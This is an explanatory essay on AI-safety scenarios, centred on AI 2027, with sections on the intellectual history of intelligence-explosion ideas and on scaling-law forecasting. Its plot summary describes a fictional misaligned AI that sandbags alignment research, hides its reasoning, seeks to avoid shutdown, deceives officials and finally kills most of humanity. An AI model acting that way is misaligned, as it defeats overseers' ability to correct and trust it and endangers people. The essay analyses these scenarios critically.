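# Machine-Learning and Rationalist Assumptions in AI-Safety Scenarios

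## What AI-safety scenarios are and the path they treat as the default

An AI-safety scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what might follow. Their writers forecast AI mainly because they worry about its catastrophic risks, including human extinction. The best known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance. They say this while introducing the group's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what its authors think should happen instead.

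Most AI-safety scenarios follow the same path. AI companies keep training larger models, the models take over the work of AI research, progress speeds up until it produces machines far beyond human ability, and companies and governments struggle over who controls them, if anyone can. Each step rests on assumptions, some from trends in machine learning and others from older arguments about how an intelligent agent must behave.

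### Scenarios, forecasts, surveys and planning exercises

A scenario describes a single sequence of events. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to different outcomes, and might give a 50% chance of some event by 2031 without describing how the event comes about. A survey collects the opinions of many people, who may picture quite different futures when they name the same year.

Planning exercises also use stories, but planners choose several that differ from one another. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the stories differ in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations lead it. In one, the Plateau, a shortage of training data holds progress back and American investment stalls. The purpose is to help policy-makers find policies that would work across the whole range, and nobody has to believe any one story. Kokotajlo and colleagues aim instead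 for what they call "predictive accuracy".

That goal conflicts with the detail. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, acknowledges this in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview. He says a vague statement about the future is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine and dispute, even when it is unlikely.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, addresses a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

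Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They count it in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The first fictional model in *AI 2027* takes 10²⁷ to train, fifty times as many.

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, and an AI that does not match is called misaligned. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern model because its abilities are stored in an enormous set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs score well. A company can write down the principles it wants the model to follow and train towards them, but afterwards it can only infer what the model has learned from how it behaves. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on developers being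 unable to check directly whether a model has learned the intended principles.

### The story of AI 2027

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, which impress in demonstrations but do real work badly. The leading American company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, builds the world's largest data centres and uses its models for AI research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government commits to the race and begins to merge its best researchers into a collective under the fictional company DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent trails by about six months, so Chinese intelligence prepares to steal an American model.

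OpenBrain's successive agents speed up its search for better algorithms. A figure of 1.5 in the table means that one week of work with the AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

| Model | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June |
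| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because tests suggest that it could copy itself to outside servers and survive there. In February 2027 China steals the model's weights. The US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. It does much of its reasoning in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that replace English sentences and that researchers cannot read. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

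Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. As a result, it aims to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Its job is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself. Copies of Agent-3 then notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower passes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

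In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 and wins officials' trust with excellent advice and skilful lobbying. America and China, each advised by its own AI, fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them, but the successor serves the AIs' aims, not either country's. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the land they occupy.

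In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They then question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new line of models that reason in readable English. To protect the American lead, the president closes the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government, and by 2030 the United States controls a world government under UN branding. Humanity survives and grows rich, though a small committee still controls the AIs.

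### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked "what would happen next" and wrote the following one, and so on until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not steering towards any particular ending.

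The authors wrote the race ending first, following what they found most plausible at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

AI 2027 also has less evidence for the later parts of its story. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, which are analysed in separate supplements. From 2027, the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. Once the fictional AIs outclass people, it compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

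### Priors and three meanings of "default"

Forecasters rely on priors where evidence runs out. A prior is what a forecaster assumes before looking at the evidence on a particular question, and it affects how they interpret that evidence. For example, a forecaster who expects trends to continue will see two years of fast progress on coding tests as the beginning of automated research, while one who expects new technologies to stall when real organisations try to use them will see only good test scores.

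Priors matter most in deciding what counts as the default trajectory, which is the course of events a forecaster expects if nobody deliberately changes it. Readers debating *AI 2027* use "default" in three senses and often switch between them.

The default path can mean the single most likely course. The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a claim of this sort, though a weaker one than many readers assumed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the group was never confident AGI would arrive in 2027, which was only its modal, or single most likely, year. The median forecasts were later. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and Lifland by 2031.

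The most likely year for AGI can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster still gives a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. The median is later than the most likely year because there are only a few early years in which AGI could arrive and many later ones.

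Several news reports compared the old modal year with newer median-based figures and so overstated how far the authors had pushed back their forecasts. Their medians did move, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035.

Drafting a scenario one period at a time can make it too fast even when every step is the most likely one. Suppose AGI needs two stages, and each takes one year with probability 40%, two years with probability 30% and three years with probability 30%. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a total of two years, which has a probability of 16%. The most likely total is four years, at 33%. This effect could only have a limited influence on *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* took its overall timeline from Kokotajlo's median when writing began, which was 2027.

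"Default" can also mean what happens if nobody intervenes. Larsen used this sense when he told Axios, in *First look* (2026), "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo," while arguing for an international slowdown. A default of this kind is a warning, and it may be improbable if people are likely to heed it. It is also hard to refute, because a government action that changes the outcome doesn't disprove it. This sense doesn't fit *AI 2027* very well, because governments in that story intervene constantly, with cyberattacks, export controls and seats on the committee, although they don't stop racing in the race ending.

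The remaining sense is a baseline for planning. A planner may sensibly prepare for a future that is faster than the most likely one, because being caught unprepared would do so much harm. Alexander suggested a similar reading in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calling the story "an 80th percentile fast scenario". A modal year can also fall early in the distribution. In the invented example, only 30% of the probability falls in 2027 or earlier. The word "conservative" is harder to defend. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* quotes one of the authors calling the scenario "a conservative position where the trends don't change". Assuming that trends continue is cautious about surprises, but the reviewer considered the resulting dates aggressive.

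### What the plot depends on

The story depends on at least four assumptions. More compute and better algorithms must keep producing more capable models. Each model must speed up research on the next. Advanced AI must have its own goals, which persist from one task to another and which it will deceive people to protect. Finally, two sides must be in a close race, so that caution looks like conceding it.

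To test how much an assumption matters, we can ask whether changing it would change the plot. If Agent-4 had no lasting aims, there would be nothing to discover in September 2027 and no vote in October. If DeepCent were two years behind instead of two months, the members who vote to continue would lose their best argument. The race also depends on the feedback loop. The Inference reviewer expects AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding to make research somewhere between 20% and three times faster, because experiments would still have to wait for compute. At that speed, a two-month lead might stay at two months. A slower loop would also change who makes the decisions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that the story's pace leaves no time for legislation or a public campaign, so safety is left to a handful of company insiders.

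The story depends on some assumptions more than others. Alexander thinks it would change little if superhuman persuasion proved impossible, since Agent-5 gets its way largely through ordinary politics. Unreadable reasoning matters a great deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the premise about OpenBrain's lead, giving it two American rivals only a month behind, which is closer to what the group saw at the start of 2026.

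Several of these assumptions have support outside the circle of scenario writers. Shah and colleagues build Google DeepMind's safety plan on five:

1. Developers will stay within the current paradigm, which combines growing compute and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms.
2. There is no human ceiling, so AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people.
3. The timeline is uncertain, though powerful systems by 2030 are plausible.
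4. Automated research could set off accelerating improvement through a feedback loop.
5. Progress will be approximately continuous, without large jumps in ability as long as compute and research effort grow gradually.

The last item does not rule out a fast takeoff, a rapid move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. It ties ability to inputs rather than to time, so if automated research multiplied the inputs within months, ability could climb as quickly. Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if their first assumption failed. If progress under the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would become irrelevant, but much of the danger would also go away. They would have to rethink the whole plan if a different paradigm replaced the current one.

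Shah and colleagues' list covers only the first two assumptions of *AI 2027*. They treat misaligned goals as a risk to guard against, without predicting that they will appear, and they leave competitive pressure between developers largely to governance. They also defer the special dangers of superintelligence to later research, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives only nine months after the first superhuman coder.

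## Where the assumptions came from: transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists

Most of the plot of *AI 2027* existed decades before anyone trained a large language model. The writers who developed that plot quoted one another, and many knew one another, but they disagreed about what kind of machine would start the events.

### Good, Vinge and the transhumanists

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, supplied the central argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would more likely than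 not arrive before 2000. Later writers seldom repeat these claims, which organism.earth has collected. His argument outlasted the missed date because it doesn't depend on a particular date or design. It also doesn't specify how much better each machine would be or how long each redesign would take, and forecasters still disagree about both.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and added a predicted date, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote, while admitting that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He thought governments could not stop it even if they all understood the danger, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure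 that somebody else got there first. In *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee who vote to keep using Agent-4 reason in much the same way.

Scenario writers dropped other parts of the essay. Vinge saw AI as only one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, alongside computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI. He also used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. *AI 2027* describes events well past that point, up to 2030.

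Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, took up these ideas. Globaia's summary of a history of the movement dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote to the Extropians mailing list, where members discussed superintelligence as a practical matter long before AI safety was a field. The scenario writers inherited that practical attitude but lost much of the list's optimism. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (Stellar Moments, 2026) summarises a January 2026 event at which Yudkowsky debated Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky argued that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence as a black box. More replied that too much caution also threatens humanity's future.

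### Yudkowsky's institute and the rationalist blogs

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, originally to hasten superintelligence. He later decided that superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and the organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent a disaster.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short position paper, already contains much of the plot of later AI-safety scenarios. According to the paper, an AI need not hate people to kill them, because it may have other uses for the resources they live on. It might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. The competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, and the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win an arms race.

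The institute pictured the technology very differently, suspecting that AI was "primarily a software problem" that needed new insight. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so whoever found the insight might already have enough computing power to run many fast copies of the program. This was one of the institute's main reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky and colleagues also hoped to get strong guarantees about an AI's motives by examining its code, much as someone reading the code of the chess program Deep Blue might see that it searches for winning positions. Developers cannot examine the weights of a modern model in that way.

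The institute was also wary of scenarios. "We are interested in rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling," it wrote in the statement. The statement cites a 2009 conference paper by several of the same people on moving AI futurism from stories to probability distributions.

In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 he launched the forum LessWrong. His essays taught readers to express their beliefs as probabilities, a habit the AI forecasters inherited directly. They also suggested that people could become far more rational by learning the psychology of bias. Much of that psychology later failed to replicate, and the forum's members, who came to call themselves rationalists, put more of their trust in open argument with one another.

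### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the bloggers Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length over whether a small project could improve an AI so quickly that it took over the world. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up without having displaced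 any competitors. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap grows when a product depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when information leaks, standards are shared or firms need one another's products. Farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier leaps in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to leaked information.

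Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. His post *Hard Takeoff* compares an AI that rewrites its own thinking to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. He argued that such a process should either peter out or "go FOOM", because only an oddly exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. One reader objected that the growth rate could take any value, with no sharp line between slow and fast. Another described something much like a neural network, expecting the AI's code to be small and its mind to consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, which the AI might find very hard to reorganise.

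Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the technology very well. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more than scale. Hanson predicted the industry better, since large companies made progress through many small improvements and their rivals copied them within months.

*AI 2027* borrows from both. OpenBrain resembles UberTool because it keeps Agent-2 to itself and uses it to build the next model. The story also has a very large leak, when China steals the weights, and a rival that stays close behind. Hanson's main objection depends on whether many copies of an AI can replace the large outside community that Engelbart lacked.

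### From hand-written code to trained networks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wider public. It kept the ideas that the leading project might gain a decisive advantage and that an AI might behave well only while it was weak. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate by that standard. He also discussed brain emulation and biological enhancement at length, but later scenarios mostly left them out.

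The success of deep learning changed expectations about who would build advanced AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky and his colleagues discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, who later led the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now", though he did not insist that the right project be "in MIRI's basement". A basement project was imaginable if AI mainly needed insight, but it became much less plausible once companies were improving their models by spending more on training. Each model was visibly better than the last, so forecasters could plot a trend.

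Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did much of this work. From 2020 it published long "worldview" reports to guide its own grants. Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain, and her median date for one was around 2050. Tom Davidson later modelled a takeoff in which AI gradually automates more of the economy and of research. The AI Futures Project also focused on compute but relied more on trends in what models can do. It brought back the storytelling that the Singularity Institute had disowned, though Larsen came from that institute, by then called MIRI, and Alexander was an early LessWrong writer.

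The shift from assuming sudden progress to assuming gradual progress caused a long dispute. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected many slightly weaker systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived, while Yudkowsky still expected a jump. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explains that a gradual takeoff would give governments time to test AIs just below human level and prepare, but economic and political competition would shape an outcome that nobody controlled. A sudden takeoff would give little warning, and most people would still be dismissing the danger shortly before it came. *AI 2027* combines the two views, with gradual progress until 2027 and then changes too fast for ordinary politics.

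People who expected an intelligence explosion therefore kept expecting one even when AI no longer resembled the machine they had first imagined. A sceptic would be only partly right to say that they had settled on the conclusion and then found a new mechanism for it, because Good's argument never required hand-written code. They also changed their forecasts with the evidence. They had first predicted that one small team would produce a jump that might take hours, and later predicted a climb over many months at several large companies.

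### Expected value and future generations

Effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area from about 2010, gave people a reason to work on these scenarios. Its members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. They often compare causes by expected value, multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this method, a harm to a billion people counts a thousand times as much as the same harm to a million. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born.

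Suppose AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, after which society recovers, and a 1% chance of causing human extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, and humanity might have 100 billion descendants if it survives, which is nearly eight centuries of births at the present rate.

| Outcome | Probability | Lives lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | 80% | 10 million | 8 million |
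| Extinction, counting people alive now | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction, counting descendants too | 1% | 108 billion | 1.08 billion |

The recoverable disaster is eighty times as likely as extinction, but extinction has ten times the expected loss even if only people alive today are counted. On that count, extinction has the larger expected loss until its probability falls below 1 in 1,000. If descendants are counted too, the threshold drops to about 1 in 13,500.

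A person choosing what to work on also has to consider how much their work would change the odds. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would save an expected 800,000 of the people alive now, as many as cutting the risk of the recoverable disaster from 80% to 72%. The second task might be easier, particularly if nobody knows how to do the first.

Most scenario writers have time for only a few stories. If they choose by expected loss, they will write about a takeover and leave out mass unemployment that governments eventually fix. That may be sensible, but it means readers can infer very little about how likely a takeover is from the number of stories about one.

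A well-known weakness of this method is that if the future could contain trillions of people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction can outweigh almost any ordinary harm. Philosophers call arguments of this kind "Pascal's mugging". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that effective altruists generally treat them as a paradox to solve, and that people who worry about AI think the danger is likely and near. Many of them give probabilities of 10% or more, and at 10% the expected deaths among people alive today come to 800 million. Counting future generations then adds little to the case for working on AI, and the dispute is over whether the probability is really that high.

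Expected-value reasoning can also influence whom governments believe. A talk announced in RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* argues that such reasoning gives "decisive reason" to assume that researchers who fear superintelligence are broadly correct. High stakes can justify precautions against an unlikely event, but they do not make the event more likely.

Some effective altruists think the movement's attention has become too narrow. William MacAskill, one of its founders, argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that other problems are together at least as important as technical alignment and biological risks. These problems include coups by people using AI, the concentration of power and the welfare of AIs. He adds that someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely may find this argument weak.

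### Funding, forums and publishing

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors study how this community sustains itself. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Such former students now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach governments by several routes.

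In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, paid for by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, sped this up with grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on. MacAskill writes that AI safety now has its own institutions and that its student groups often displace effective-altruist ones. He expects billions of dollars in new donations from hundreds of people whose assets have risen with the value of AI. Some of that money would pay for research on AI's dangers.

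Much of the community's work appears on forums and websites instead of in journals. This lets writers respond to a new model within days, and anyone can criticise them in public, though the critics are mostly people who already read the forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

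*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares this community's views with those of other AI experts, using a survey of 111 researchers and engineers. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and one that saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar things, such as resources.

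The least worried experts also knew the least about such concepts. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. But people who already worry about AI may seek out this literature, in which case teaching it to others might change few minds. The sample was small. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship. The answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, which has probably moved many academics closer to the safety researchers' view on whether current methods can reach AGI.

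### Gebru and Torres's critique

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, gives their thesis that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI have their roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

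Gebru and Torres drew on the movements' own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and that the other ideologies in the bundle grew out of it or share its members. Gebru and Torres say the ideologies also share a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, discriminatory attitudes, and billionaire backers. They argue that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

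They also make an engineering argument, which does not depend on transhumanists' interest in AI. A bridge or a medical device has a stated purpose, and engineers can test whether it is safe for that purpose. A system meant to do everything has no such boundary, so nobody can write adequate tests for it. They recommend building systems with a narrow, well-defined use.

Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, but denies that these amount to a single ideology. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech but disagree about most policies. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Gebru and Torres concede, as Jaiswal notes, that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views. Their evidence clearly shows who read whom and who funded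 what. It is weaker evidence that ideology drives the race to build AGI, since companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems that can do almost any job.

### When an idea's origin counts as evidence

The origin of an idea affects how much we can learn from people's agreement about it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, whether some early transhumanists were eugenicists has no bearing on whether a larger network will write better code.

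Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and then hears that five experts expect one. Suppose also that an expert is twice as likely to expect a fast takeoff if one is coming as if one isn't. If the five reached their views independently, each view doubles the odds, which rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. If four of them adopted the first one's opinion, the odds double only once, and the probability rises to 18%.

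Real forecasters fall somewhere between these cases. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI-safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world, without deferring to others. This reduces direct copying but cannot remove the effect of having read the same books and forums.

The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's safety plan, which shares several assumptions with *AI 2027*. MacAskill quotes a list of prominent AI figures who have written on the Effective Altruism Forum and are at least close to the movement, and it includes the plan's lead author, Rohin Shah. Shah and colleagues also have experience inside a leading laboratory, so their agreement is still some evidence for these assumptions, though weaker than agreement from people who had never encountered the ideas. Measurements are less affected by this problem, because a critic who rejects the whole tradition from Good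 onwards can still check whether larger models keep improving.

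## Extending trend lines: scaling laws, compute and task length

Machine-learning researchers can predict quite accurately how a model's errors will shrink as they give it more compute and data. But AI-safety forecasters want to know when a model will be able to do a skilled person's job, and they have tried three ways to get from the first prediction to the second. The dates in *AI 2027* rely heavily on the newest, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete.

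### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Developers then test the model on text it has not seen and calculate its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a 10% chance every time would have a loss of about 2.3. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 10 for this model.

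A scaling law is a fitted equation relating loss to compute, model size and data. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss followed a power law in compute, as long as neither size nor data held the model back:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

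Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a fuller equation:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is not perfectly predictable.

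DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the equation gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The equation gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tests. Developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text.

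The equation also implies diminishing returns to compute. If DeepMind had given Chinchilla ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, its loss would have fallen from 1.937 to 1.865. Another tenfold increase would have taken it only to 1.814. These figures assume the same training method, and a better method would change the equation's constants.

The equation does not relate a loss of 1.865 to any particular skill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Two models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning,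 a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Comparisons with brains and schoolchildren

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used the human brain to relate compute to ability. She estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to reach age 30. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her estimates fell between the two. For these, she assumed a neural network about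 as powerful as a brain and used machine-learning trends to estimate how much training it would need. The result depended heavily on how long the model had to work before receiving feedback on whether it had succeeded.

Cotra gave each estimate a weight and then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the result depends heavily on the weights. She was rightly wary of the lifetime estimate, giving it a weight of only 5%. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as a human brain uses in childhood, and GPT-4 still could not do most jobs. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that the compute one kind of mind needs doesn't show how much a different design would need.

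In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a simpler comparison by counting tenfold gains in "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. Each was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. He expected another three to six tenfold gains between 2023 and 2027, and so a jump of about the same size, from the high-school student to a system that could do an AI researcher's job. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning giving models tools, time to reason and other ways to use abilities they already had.

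School ages are a poor unit for measuring AI progress, because GPT-4 already knew far more than any high-school student but was much worse at finishing a week's project. Aschenbrenner's method also assumes that ability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, and he had only a few generations of models to judge by. Later evidence supports his forecast of rapid progress better than his account of its causes. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer.

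### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced a direct measure of ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may finish them much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for an 80% success rate, which are shorter.

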